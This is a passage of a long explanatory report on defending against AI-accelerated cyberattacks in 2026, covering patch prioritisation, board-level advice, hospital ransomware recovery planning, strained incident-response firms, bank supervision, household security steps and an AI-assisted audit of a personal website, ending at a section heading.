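Missing product names may be a bigger problem. A company's scanner can automatically compare its inventory with the catalogue only if entries name the affected software in a form that a computer can match. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, quotes Tom Alrich, who works on such identifiers, as saying that "a huge and growing percentage" of new entries lack such a name. Even a company with a perfect inventory could therefore miss a flaw in software it uses.

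CISA, which funds the catalogue, published a plan in September to improve the entries and how the programme is run. Alrich supports the whole plan but says it won't solve the identifier problem. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck sees the plan as a basis for a future framework and wants CISA to publish the quality measurements it could already make. The catalogue's future has been uncertain since 2025, when its contract nearly lapsed. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to write CISA's role into law.

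### Two hundred flaws a week

A hypothetical company illustrates how ranking flaws can help. Its scanner finds 200 new flaws a week, but its staff can fix only 120, or 24 per working day. The backlog grows by 80 a week and reaches 800 after ten weeks.

If the staff fix flaws in the order they arrive, a new one now waits almost seven weeks behind 800 others, which is far too long for a flaw like the one in GitLab.

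Suppose instead that they check each new flaw against the inventory, the KEV and EPSS, and find that 20 of the 200 are on exposed machines and likely to be attacked. They fix those 20 first, which takes less than a day, and have capacity for 100 of the other 180 that week. The backlog still grows by 80, but ranking the flaws has cut the wait for the most dangerous ones from seven weeks to about a day.

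### When attackers can afford the unlikely flaws

Ranking flaws works because attackers have been selective about which ones they exploit, and EPSS is trained on their choices. If exploits become easy to produce, attackers can try flaws that weren't worth the trouble before, which could make both EPSS and Microsoft's ratings of Windows flaws less reliable.

Moody's expects smaller companies to become more attractive targets as attacks get cheaper. No criminal would have spent a month studying a flaw in a program with 300 users, but some might spend an afternoon of computing time on one.

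Suppose each of the 800 flaws in the invented company's backlog has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of letting an attacker in. If the chances are independent, the company has about an 8% chance of a break-in through the backlog each month. If exploits become easier to make and each flaw's chance rises to 1 in 1,000, no single flaw looks urgent, but the monthly chance of a break-in rises to about 55%.

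There is little sign of this so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had used about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked between July and September mentioned AI as part of an attack. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says that company boards confuse a real explosion in discovery with an explosion in attacks, which "hasn't materialized". But VulnCheck's figure is from July, before GLM-5.3, and Rapid7's covers only about a month in which anyone could download the model. Attackers may not have changed their habits yet.

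For now, organisations should keep ranking flaws but check whether the ranking still works. Whenever CISA adds a flaw to the KEV, a company can check whether that flaw was in its slow queue. If the slow queue contains such flaws more and more often, the estimates are out of date. If the number of urgent flaws at the invented company rose from 20 a week to 150, even a perfect ranking would leave 30 dangerous flaws open, because its staff can fix only 120.

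The company would then have to fix more flaws with the same staff. One way is to organise the work by update instead of by flaw. One Firefox update can fix well over a hundred flaws, and an organisation that lets browsers update themselves gets all of those fixes without having to rank the flaws. Removing an unused program also removes all its flaws, including undiscovered ones. Staff can then spend their time on the systems that need testing before each update.

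### When a patch must wait

Sometimes an organisation can't patch in time because the update breaks something, the only person who understands the system is on holiday, or no patch exists. The organisation can still make an attack harder.

The quickest measure is usually a filter that blocks requests resembling the attack. CrowdSec sends such filters, which it calls virtual patches, to hundreds of thousands of servers. An organisation can install one without changing the vulnerable program, but an attacker may find a variant of the request that gets through. The filter therefore gives the organisation a few extra days, and somebody should be responsible for installing the real patch by a set date.

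An organisation that can do without the vulnerable feature can switch it off, which is more reliable. For GitLab, watchTowr suggested blocking GraphQL requests from people who weren't logged in, or ending public access to projects. A company that had made a project public by accident would lose nothing by ending public access, but an open-source project uses its server to share code with outsiders.

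An organisation can also take the whole service off the public internet. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for American researchers, advised anyone who couldn't upgrade GitLab immediately to block access to it. Staff can often keep working through a VPN, a private connection that admits only people with an account. Under CISA's new rules, taking a machine off the public internet also gives an agency more time to patch it. But this doesn't stop an attacker who has already taken over an employee's laptop, so the organisation still needs the patch.

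By 21 August, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *GitLab security advisory (AV26-827)* (2026) was citing reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Administrators who blocked access that day still had to check their server logs from before the block for signs of an attack, and watchTowr had published a piece of text to search for.

Moving to a hosted service takes too long to help in an emergency, but it may prevent the next one. The provider can patch before it announces a flaw, as GitLab did, and it has staff on duty when a small company doesn't. However, the customer then depends on the provider's security, and a single break-in there can expose thousands of customers. Some organisations also can't legally store their data with an outside company. Still, a firm that can't be sure of having someone to patch its server within two days, even during the August holidays, is probably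 safer with a hosted service.

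## The Five Eyes call to action: preparing organisations for attacks that succeed

Some attackers will get in however fast an organisation patches, because they have a zero-day, a stolen password or the address of a forgotten server. But the organisation can limit what an intruder can reach and prepare to recover quickly. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries asked company boards to do both, warning in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that "breaches will occur".

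### What the agencies asked of boards

The agencies addressed boards because a company's leaders control its budget and can order a profitable service offline. They want boards to find out how ready the company is, give its head of security enough authority and money, and be confident that its defences will work during a real attack. The agencies list five actions: connect fewer systems to the outside world, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, restrict access to critical ones, and rehearse for a break-in.

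The Five Eyes agencies thought AI models would exceed the industry's expectations within months, not years. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) adds that AI shortens the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is used, so a company's assumptions about risk go out of date in months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than ten weeks after the agencies' warning. A board that reviewed its risks once a year, in June, would have been relying on an outdated assessment by September.

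Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that security professionals have given all of this advice for years, if not decades, and that a US Senate hearing discussed it in 1998. At that hearing, seven members of the hacker group L0pht said they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. They had spent years learning how to do it. Schneier argues that AI lets people do such damage without the skill, and without the professional norms that people tend to absorb while learning it.

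Schneier still calls the advice excellent, and most of it works whichever flaw the attacker uses. But organisations that have ignored it since 1998 may ignore it again. The agencies set no deadlines, and they don't say which of the five actions a company should take if it can afford only one.

### Limiting what an intruder can do

Many intruders start with a stolen password, which they often get by luring an employee to a fake sign-in page. A code sent by text message doesn't fully prevent this, because the employee may type the code into the fake page too. A security key or passkey is safer because it works only at the real website's address, so the fake page gets nothing it can use. Researchers at Google and two American universities reported in 2019 that text-message codes had stopped 76% of targeted attacks on accounts, while nobody who used only security keys had fallen for one. Security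 keys and passkeys don't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the server, because that attacker doesn't have to sign in.

Dividing a network limits how many machines an attacker can reach from the first one. In 2017, malware called WannaCry encrypted the files on one computer and then spread by itself to others on the same network. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone, and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. If 1,000 computers share one network, an intruder on any of them can try to attack the other 999. If the owner divides them into ten groups of 100 and blocks all traffic between groups, the intruder can reach only 99 others. In practice, departments have to exchange data, so some routes stay open, and an organisation should regularly close the ones it no longer uses.

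Permissions work in a similar way. An intruder who takes over a receptionist's account can do whatever the receptionist can do, which should include booking appointments but not installing software or deleting backups. Administrators need greater powers, so they should have a second account that they use only for administrative work, not for e-mail. These limits are inconvenient because staff sometimes have to wait for access, and they will share passwords if they wait too often.

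AI may weaken barriers like these because it makes retrying easy for attackers. Suppose an intruder has to pass five barriers and has an 80% chance of passing each one. The chance of passing all five is about 33% (0.8^5). With three independent tries at each barrier, that chance rises to about 96%. A barrier that blocks one attempt will often block the next one too, so the real increase should be smaller. Still, barriers work much better if someone notices the failed attempts.

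To notice intruders, an organisation collects records of sign-ins, new programs and unusual transfers of data, and keeps them on a separate machine where the intruders can't erase them. It can also plant a fake administrator account that nobody has a reason to use, so any attempt to sign in raises an alarm. Somebody then has to act on the alarm. Attackers spent eight weeks inside the network of Ireland's health service in 2021 before encrypting its systems, even though antivirus software had detected them in the second week.

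AI-assisted intruders may leave defenders much less time to respond. Murphy and Stone cite a security company's demonstration in which AI agents stole data orders of magnitude faster than in similar earlier attacks. Software can respond within seconds by disconnecting a suspicious computer, but a false alarm could cut off a machine in an operating theatre. A hospital might let software disconnect office computers automatically but require a person's approval for clinical ones.

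### Backups that work, and work without computers

A backup helps only if the attacker can't destroy it. In a 2024 survey of organisations hit by ransomware, Sophos found that attackers tried to reach the backups in 94% of cases and succeeded in more than half of those attempts. The median cost of recovery was $3 million for organisations whose backups were compromised and $375,000 for the others. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. Backups also probably don't explain the whole difference, because organisations that guard them well are likely to do other things well too.

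The safest backup is one kept off the network, such as a disconnected disk or tape. An organisation should also keep several older copies, because the newest may already contain the intruder's software. It should practise restoring them onto empty machines, since a backup program can report success for years while leaving out a file that the others depend on. Backups don't help against an attacker who threatens to publish stolen data.

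In 2017, malware called NotPetya wiped out most of the shipping company Maersk's computers. A copy of its user accounts survived only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server before the malware arrived. The company reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days, while staff took bookings and moved containers manually. Its chairman later said volume had fallen by only 20%. Manual work can keep a surprising amount of a business going, though few organisations have as many people to call on.

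A second sign-in step shows smaller benefits in comparisons of whole organisations than in tests of single accounts. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' security questionnaires with their insurance claims in 2023. Companies that required a second sign-in step for everything important were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, while those that had removed unneeded functions from their systems and tightened the settings were more than five times less likely. Security keys can protect an account almost perfectly but protect a company much less, because the attacker can look for another way in.

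Such comparisons can't separate the effect of a measure from the effect of good management, and all these figures predate GLM-5.3. There is even less evidence for separating networks or holding exercises, because organisations rarely do either without also changing other things. The case for them rests mostly on how attacks work and what went wrong in known ones.

### A hospital without its main systems for 72 hours

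Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people. A hospital's plan for an attack should therefore start with the care its patients need, then identify the computers that care depends on.

Suppose that at two o'clock on a Saturday morning, malware encrypts the main servers of a 300-bed hospital. Staff lose access to patient records, laboratory results, scans and e-mail. The night manager is allowed to disconnect the hospital from the internet without asking anyone, because waiting an hour could mean losing the backups. By three o'clock the chief operating officer is in charge. The medical director decides which patients the hospital can treat safely, and the head of IT decides when a system is clean enough to use. Only the chief executive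 may decide whether to pay a ransom, after speaking to the police and a lawyer. Each of them has a deputy and a printed list of phone numbers.

| Time since the attack | Care | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 hours | Wards switch to paper, and ambulances take stroke and major trauma patients elsewhere | IT staff isolate the network and check that the offline backups are intact |
| 4–24 hours | Urgent operations, births and walk-in emergencies continue, but planned operations stop | IT staff rebuild the sign-in system on clean machines |
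| 24–48 hours | Laboratory staff deliver urgent results by phone or on foot until their system returns | Medication records come back first, then the laboratory |
| 48–72 hours | Ambulances return once doctors can view scans reliably | Scans come back, then appointments, while e-mail and payroll wait |

The IT staff restore the sign-in system first, although patients don't need it directly, because the other systems use it to check who may see a record. Before restoring anything, they also have to find out how the attacker got in and close that route. Otherwise the attacker may get in the same way, and they may have to start again.

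The wards can work on paper only if they have prepared for it. Nurses need to know each patient's drugs and allergies, so one computer on every ward keeps a recent copy of these records and can print it without the network. Somebody has to replace that copy every few hours, and newer staff have to learn to use a paper drug chart.

The order of recovery matters because restoring data takes time. Suppose the hospital has 120 terabytes of backups and can restore two terabytes an hour. Restoring everything takes 60 hours, so if it can't start until hour 24, it finishes at hour 84. The medication and laboratory data make up only 20 terabytes, so they can be back by hour 34 if the hospital restores them first. The hospital would have to test a restore to learn its real speed. It should also plan time to type up the notes kept on paper during the outage. If a day's notes take 20 minutes per patient,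 three days on paper leave 300 hours of typing.

An exercise can begin with managers talking through the first night of an attack. Ideally, one ward then works a real shift using paper instead of computers, while the IT staff restore a real system to spare machines and time themselves. The organisers should send one important person home without warning, since an attack may well come while that person is on holiday.

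Even a good 72-hour plan may be too short. Within a week, the attackers gave Ireland's health service the key to unlock its data, but restoring nearly all its systems still took about four months, until September. The invented hospital should decide on the second day what it will do on the fourth, such as moving patients to other hospitals or borrowing staff from them.

### October, when the experts were busy

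Many plans rely on outside experts arriving within hours, but in October 2026 some couldn't. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that Guy Segal of the Israeli security company Sygnia realized his company had reached its limit when an Asian client reported a break-in on 29 October. Sygnia turned away as many victims that day as in the first six months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026). Some of the criminals were overworked too, and one group told an American company to wait before paying because it was too busy and would come back later.

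Other companies' experiences varied widely:

| Company | What it reported for October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many requests for help from existing customers |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Kroll | 72% increase from a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | 41% increase from a year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% increase from a year earlier |
| Sophos | Close to last year's level, but 23% more billable hours |
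| Huntress | Close to last year's level |

These companies count different things, and a request for help may come from a customer who only wants to know whether PHP2Shell affects them. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 said that minor intrusions had become more common but serious cases had not, and he disputed the claim that AI-assisted hackers had overrun defenders. The figures also don't show how much of the rise AI caused.

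Investigations that one consultant could once handle now needed five to 20 people, according to Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at Palo Alto Networks, in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026). A firm with 100 consultants could work on 20 cases at most, where it might once have managed 100. Bettencourt moved staff from other projects, and his subcontractors had no spare people. False alarms also took up time. A team at the security company Armadin spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work.

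Some of Sabin's interviewees expected the strain to last 12 to 18 months. Jones (2026) reports in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* that researchers at Palo Alto Networks were warning by early December that security teams would have to reorganise to handle the workload.

An organisation can sign a contract with a response firm in advance, so that it doesn't have to negotiate during an attack. But all of the firm's customers may call in the same week, so the invented hospital's staff should be able to manage alone for the first day or two. They should know how to isolate a machine, preserve the evidence and start restoring systems.

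### Old systems and few staff

A small water utility or school may have nobody who can do that. Murphy and Stone call such places "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to adopt well-known precautions. Large companies can also belong to this group, as Equifax did. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor sign-in, and 19% had trained their staff in security during the previous year.

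Neglecting security could be a reasonable risk while attackers' time was expensive. If an attack on a small firm takes $5,000 worth of a criminal's time and brings in $1,000 on average, criminals have no financial reason to try. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the same firm becomes worth attacking, although nothing about it has changed. Murphy and Stone expected many such firms to wait for an attack before spending more on security. They warned in 2025 that a wave of attacks would then leave everyone competing for the same few experts, much as happened to some victims in October.

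Murphy and Stone suggest that these firms start by giving one senior person the authority to order security changes, and by choosing suppliers with good security records. They also want governments to let people sue a company that loses their data through negligence, and to set a legal minimum for reasonable care. The risk of being sued could push a large company with a legal department to improve its security. Murphy and Stone concede that it may have little effect on small companies, so they also propose public subsidies for security audits and services.

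*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a plan from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further for critical infrastructure in the United States. CSIS wants Congress to require or reward finding and fixing flaws, and to fund small businesses, open-source projects and local utilities. The federal government would require minimum security in the software it buys. A new research centre, supervised by CISA, would collect reports of break-ins and publish trends every quarter, so that a utility could learn from attacks on others. CSIS also recommends AI systems that watch for attacks and repair weaknesses. The best results so far come from pilots and controlled settings, as CSIS acknowledges, so a water utility with 20-year-old controls shouldn't count on these systems yet.

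Part of the plan builds on Gold Eagle, a national clearinghouse for software flaws that President Trump ordered in June, with the Treasury in the lead, and that the administration announced in July. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme at the Aspen Institute, notes that nobody has explained how Gold Eagle will help organisations that can't fix the flaws it tells them about. It argues that the US government has prioritised restricting AI models over helping critical infrastructure. It wants CISA to publish a catalogue of useful AI tools, as the agency did with free security tools in 2022, and to train people to judge the tools' results. Without that training, a small utility would get a long list of possible flaws and not know which ones matter.

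Shared services address the shortage of staff more directly. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays. No small utility can afford that, but if 20 utilities share the team, each pays for a quarter of a post. Some American states and regions already run shared monitoring centres. Volunteers can also help, through the Cyber Resilience Corps or university clinics whose students advise local organisations. Ann Cleaveland of the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed combining these groups in a network called Project Kaleidoscope.

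A volunteer can set up security keys or test a backup in a weekend, and these are probably the two best uses of a volunteer's time at a small organisation. But a utility can't rely on volunteers to answer the phone during an attack, and volunteers can't pay to replace its controls. If a utility can't replace an old system, it should at least disconnect that system from the internet and make sure the operators can run the pumps by hand.

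### What supervisors asked of banks

Banks have more money and staff than water utilities, and supervisors who can insist on improvements. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, those supervisors began to ask what banks were doing about it. In May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, warned that the best models could already do more than a skilled human hacker. They told firms to prepare to fix many flaws at once, including those in suppliers' software, and to recover quickly from disruption. They also suggested that firms check whether they had suitable insurance. They said none of these expectations was new.

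The European Central Bank (ECB) went further and set a deadline. On 7 July it wrote to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises and asked for an action plan by 31 October (ECB, 2026). Besides urgent work on systems exposed to the internet, the plans had to cover replacing outdated technology, crisis management and recovery. Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks* that the banks included the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. On 25 June, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, had warned that cyber defences could collapse and that the time to respond had shrunk from days to minutes, according to Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences*.

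American supervisors were slower. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that they had set no formal expectations about AI and cyber risk at the end of May. By October, regulators on both sides of the Atlantic were examining whether banks could recover from a serious disruption (Ofonagoro, 2026, in *Banks Are Embracing AI*).

A deadline makes a board discuss the subject, but it may produce a document that nobody uses. Murphy and Stone cite 2014 research on American healthcare, which found that voluntary investment made before an attack was the strongest sign of good security. Organisations that invest without pressure may be better run, so the finding doesn't prove that compulsion fails. But it does suggest that the ECB should watch banks restore a system, not only read their plans for doing so.

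In November, Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported that the ECB's latest review had found cybersecurity or IT weaknesses at 92% of lenders. Nearly three-quarters got poor scores, which is more worrying, since a thorough inspector will find some weakness at almost any bank. The EU's other financial authorities had warned in July that banks' unresolved weaknesses could become more serious as threats accelerated (ESAs, *ESA statement on frontier AI models*, 2026).

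Banks can't fix all of this themselves because they run software from the same few large suppliers as everyone else. Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* on 3 December that European authorities faced calls to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on big technology companies' poor patching.

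## Households and small website owners in October 2026

Households depend on much of the same software as banks, but no regulator checks how they prepare, and few have anyone to call when something goes wrong. People can protect their own accounts, devices and files and prepare for a few days without a service, but they can't repair their bank's servers or fix a flaw in PHP.

### October's advice

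Two days after the PHP2Shell patches, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *The Hackening* that many people at a small conference the week before expected the internet to become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. Some feared that people would have to assume an attacker controlled any phone connected to it. Mowshowitz gave modest advice. He recommended some basic preparation, as a precaution that takes little effort, and told readers not to panic or cancel travel plans.

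The most complete list for individuals appeared a week later, in ABC News' *A 'code red' for cybersecurity* (2026). Most of it would have been familiar ten years ago, though Langford (2026), in *Essential Cyber Security Tips for Personal Online Safety*, warns that such advice expires as criminals adapt. Sorting the advice by threat shows where it stops helping:

| Threat | What a person can do | What they can't prevent |
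|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | Use a password manager and passkeys or a second sign-in step, and close unused accounts | A break-in at the service itself |
| Unpatched devices | Turn on automatic updates, replace unsupported devices, delete unused apps | Attacks on flaws that have no released fix |
| Fraud by imitation | Call back, agree on a code word, freeze credit | Criminals getting hold of their details or voice |
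| Loss of files | Keep a backup on a disconnected drive | Theft of the files |
| Failure of a service | Keep a few days' food, water and cash | The failure |

### Stolen passwords

Criminals who steal passwords from one website try them on many others. In 2023 they got into about 14,000 accounts at the genetic-testing company 23andMe this way. They then collected data on 6.9 million people through a feature that connects relatives, so most of the victims lost data because someone else had reused a password.

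A password manager creates and stores a different password for each site, so a password stolen from one site won't work on the others. It also checks the web address before filling in a password, so it won't fill in a bank password on a fake bank page. *Personal security / Internet opsec / anti-doxxing 101*, by jamiedubs, recommends a password manager over everything else on its list. Keeping all the passwords in one place is a risk, so the manager itself needs a long password and a second sign-in step.

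Good evidence supports using a second login step. The 2019 study by Google and two universities also found that text-message codes stopped 96% of mass phishing attacks and every automated attack. Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that accounts with a second step were about 99% less likely to be compromised, though some of that difference may come from the kind of person who turns it on. In 2021, Google switched on a second step for more than 150 million people, and takeovers of their accounts fell by half. That result is probably a better guide to what an average person gains, because these people hadn't asked for the second step.

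Criminals can collect sign-in codes on fake sign-in pages. They can also persuade a phone company to move a victim's number to their own SIM card, which lets them receive codes sent to that number. ABC News suggests asking the phone company to block such transfers.

A passkey avoids both tricks. The user's phone or computer creates two linked keys for one website, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. When the user signs in, the site sends a random number, the user approves with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The site checks the signature with the public key. A fake site can't get a signature that works on the real one, and a thief who copies the real site's database finds only public keys. Passkeys don't help if an attacker steals the cookies that keep someone signed in. GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks could steal these cookies even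 from people who had installed every update.

People who lose their only phone or security key may lock themselves out of their accounts. Myers therefore keeps several physical keys and, for some accounts, recovery codes on paper (*How I manage my accounts, devices, and backups*, 2026). E-mail is a sensible account to secure first, because anyone who controls a person's e-mail can reset most of their other passwords.

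Closing old accounts leaves attackers fewer places to steal a person's data from. If someone has 150 accounts and each service has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, they can expect three breaches a year. Closing 50 accounts brings that down to two. But finding 50 forgotten accounts takes hours, and some companies keep the data after an account is closed, so it is enough to close the few that hold identity documents, card numbers or private messages.

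### Phones and routers without fixes

Automatic updates take almost no effort and protect against attackers who rely on published flaws. The WannaCry worm spread in 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and computers with the fix installed were safe from its spread. Axios's *Here's how to secure your digital life as AI security warnings rise* (Scribner, 2026) notes that attackers can tamper with updates, but that built-in checks help confirm where an update came from. For almost every household, turning updates off is riskier than leaving them on.

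Automatic updates can't protect a device once its maker stops releasing them. People notice when a phone gets old, but few check whether their router still gets updates, even though it sits between every device in the home and the internet. In January 2024 the US government announced that it had removed malware from hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. Hackers linked to China had used the routers to hide attacks on critical infrastructure. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received fixes, and their owners had little reason to notice that anything was wrong.

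Makers usually publish the date when support for a device ends. Someone who rents a router from their internet provider can often get a new one free. Replacing a phone costs more, so people should first replace the one they use for banking and e-mail. A second-hand phone with four years of updates left is a better buy than a new one with one year left.

Deleting an unused app removes its flaws and its access to contacts, photos or location. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps a household, but checking most phones takes ten minutes or less. Unused browser extensions are also worth deleting, because many can read every page the user visits.

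### Familiar voices

A recognizable voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling. Barrington, Cooper and Farid reported in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time.

If a relative calls from an unfamiliar number and asks for money, Scribner advises hanging up and calling their usual number. A fraudster can imitate the voice and sometimes the displayed number, but usually can't answer the relative's real phone. Scribner and ABC News also recommend a family code word. An improvised question can work too. In 2024 a Ferrari executive, suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive, asked which book he had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The evidence for code words is mostly stories like this, and a frightened grandparent may forget the word, so calling back is the better habit.

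ABC News also treats pressure to act quickly as a sign of fraud. It usually is, but October's real security warnings were urgent too, and criminals can copy them. Whether a warning is real or fake, a person can respond safely by ignoring the link in the message and opening the phone's settings or the bank's own app.

A credit freeze makes stolen personal details less useful. Lenders normally check an applicant's credit report before approving a loan, and a freeze stops the credit bureau from showing it to new lenders. Americans can freeze and unfreeze their reports at the three main bureaus for free. This is worth doing even after a theft like the one at Equifax, because people can't change their date of birth as they would a password. In US government surveys, though, most identity theft involves existing accounts, which a freeze doesn't protect. ABC News also suggests a tax PIN, which stops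 someone else from filing a return in the owner's name, and a block on transfers out of retirement accounts. Not every country offers equivalent protections.

### Files on a disconnected drive

A syncing service copies changes from one device to another, including deletions and files that malware has scrambled. Many people mistake these synced copies of their photos for a backup. Some services keep older versions, but not always for long.

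Scribner recommends copying files to a separate drive and then unplugging it. Attackers can't remotely erase a drive that is unplugged. In June 2021, they erased many My Book Live drives, which stored backups and stayed connected to the internet. They used flaws in software that the maker had not updated since 2015, and some owners lost years of photographs.

An unplugged drive in the same house won't survive a fire, so irreplaceable files need a copy elsewhere too. Someone could steal an online copy, so a commenter on *LLM tier personal computer security* encrypts the files before uploading them, though losing the password then means losing the backup. Whichever method people choose, they should open a few of the saved files on another computer once a year.

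### Three days of supplies

Britain launched its "Be Ready" campaign on 22 October, the day after PHP's emergency release. The first line of its home page, *Are you emergency ready* (2026), mentions cyberattacks alongside severe weather. PHP2Shell doesn't seem to have prompted the campaign. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) mentions storms and wildfires but not cyberattacks, and much of the advice dates from 2024.

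Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026) reports that the government suggests keeping enough bottled water and non-perishable food for three days, a battery or wind-up radio, and some cash. France, Ireland and the Netherlands use the same three-day target. That month, a cyberattack on major French supermarket chains warmed the refrigerators in hundreds of stores and spoiled the food.

Cash helps if card payments fail but the shop can still sell things, and food at home helps both then and when the shop has to close. In 2021, an attack on a software supplier disabled the tills at the Swedish supermarket chain Coop and closed about 800 shops, many of them for days, so cash would not have helped their customers.

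Some people find all this alarmist, and stockpiling has a bad reputation. The security researcher lcamtuf (2015), who wrote a guide to emergency preparation, admits that the public sees preppers as something like a doomsday cult. Britain's campaign drew the opposite complaint (Politics Home, *Government Criticised Over 'Lacklustre' National Resilience Campaign Launch*, 2026). Wes Streeting, the defence minister, said the government wanted people to be "alert but not alarmed".

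The predictions are uncertain, but the supplies are worth having regardless. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* argues that preparation does nothing if AI kills everyone and little if life goes on as normal. It helps only in disasters between those extremes, so people should choose measures that are cheap and useful in many kinds of emergency. The essay suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds. One person could get much of the "Be Ready" list in an evening for £50, and they can eat the food eventually, so it won't be wasted. A household that can't afford this can still join the free Priority Services Register, which British utilities use to identify people who need extra help during an outage.

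Alarm can itself do harm. After a cyberattack shut the Colonial Pipeline in the United States in 2021, drivers hoarded petrol and made the shortage worse. Adding a few tins of food to each weekly shop doesn't have this effect, and the situation in October 2026 doesn't justify anything more drastic. Whittaker (2026) admits in *PHP had a rough week for security* that he expected a wave of mass hacks that didn't come, though he thinks luck played a part.

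In early December, the NSA said AI developers had privately told it of discoveries that affected current cryptography, and eight technology companies and agencies in three countries called for a faster move to new encryption (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Households can't replace the encryption in their phones or their banks' websites themselves, but they can install the updates that makers use to replace it.

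### What to do first

The best order for these steps depends on what people already have. For example, a phone that doesn't get updates should come first if its owner uses it for banking. For a household starting from nothing, the following order gives the most protection for the least effort. The times are rough estimates.

| Order | Measure | Time and cost | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
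| 1 | Automatic updates on every device | 15 minutes, free | Works for years without further attention |
| 2 | A new password and a passkey or second step for e-mail and bank accounts | 30 minutes, free | E-mail can unlock most other accounts |
| 3 | A family agreement to call back | 5 minutes, free | Works however good the imitation is |
| 4 | A credit freeze, where available | 30 minutes, free | Protects details that criminals already have |
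| 5 | A backup on a disconnected drive | 1–2 hours and the price of a drive | Also covers theft and broken disks |
| 6 | A password manager for all other accounts | A few minutes per account | Prevents one breach from spreading |
| 7 | A new router or phone if the old one gets no fixes | An hour or two, and up to several hundred pounds | Essential for some homes and unnecessary for others |
| 8 | Three days' supplies and cash | An evening, about £50 per person | Long outages are rare, but the supplies suit any cause |
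| 9 | Removing unused apps and accounts | 10 minutes for apps, hours for accounts | Helps a little each time |

Scribner similarly puts updates, e-mail and bank accounts first, and leaves passwords and backups for the next day. The password manager, which jamiedubs puts first, is sixth here only because changing every password takes so long. Someone who has used one password everywhere should move it up to third.

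### Greg Brockman's website

People who run a small website also have a server or a hosting account to look after. *The Defender's Window* describes how Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked ChatGPT Work, running the public model GPT-5.6 Sol, to check the security of his personal site. The site was simple, with fixed pages stored with Amazon and Cloudflare relaying the traffic, and he expected few weaknesses.

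The model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. Brockman names three of them: strangers could send e-mail that appeared to come from his domain, the site used an insecure version of jQuery (a code library for web pages), and traffic between Cloudflare and Amazon was unencrypted.

The repairs took about an hour. Using Brockman's browser, the model changed settings in his Cloudflare account, removed jQuery and moved the site from Amazon to Cloudflare's own hosting. It also began introducing DMARC, a public instruction for how other mail systems should handle messages that fail checks on the sender's domain. It did this in stages because a strict rule can block genuine mail sent through a service the owner forgot to list.

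The hour of repairs is the more useful result, because scanners have long been able to list weak settings, but a list doesn't help an owner who doesn't know how to change them. Brockman was only vaguely familiar with many of the settings and says he wouldn't have known offhand how to configure them. Removing jQuery and simplifying the hosting also left him with less to maintain.

Many of the 13 issues probably weren't exploitable by themselves, though he could imagine an attacker combining them with other flaws. He doesn't claim that they amounted to a break-in. He runs the company that sells the model, and he gives no independent test of the site before or after, so readers can't tell how many problems the model missed.

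Brockman could describe his hosting, judge the proposed changes and notice if something broke. A florist who approves a wrong change might lose the shop's e-mail for a week without knowing why. The florist's site probably also has a booking form, a customer database and a dozen plug-ins, none of which Brockman's site had. A better test would be to give the same model to 50 ordinary site owners, have professionals attack the sites before and after the changes, and count both the weaknesses removed and the sites that stopped working.

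An ordinary owner can still use the method with some precautions. The owner should first save a copy of the site and its settings, then ask the model for a report without letting it change anything. The report should cover each problem, the proposed change and how to undo it. The owner can then approve one change at a time and check the site and e-mail after each. For anything that involves payments or customer records, it is worth hiring a professional for an hour.

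### A PHP site on 21 October

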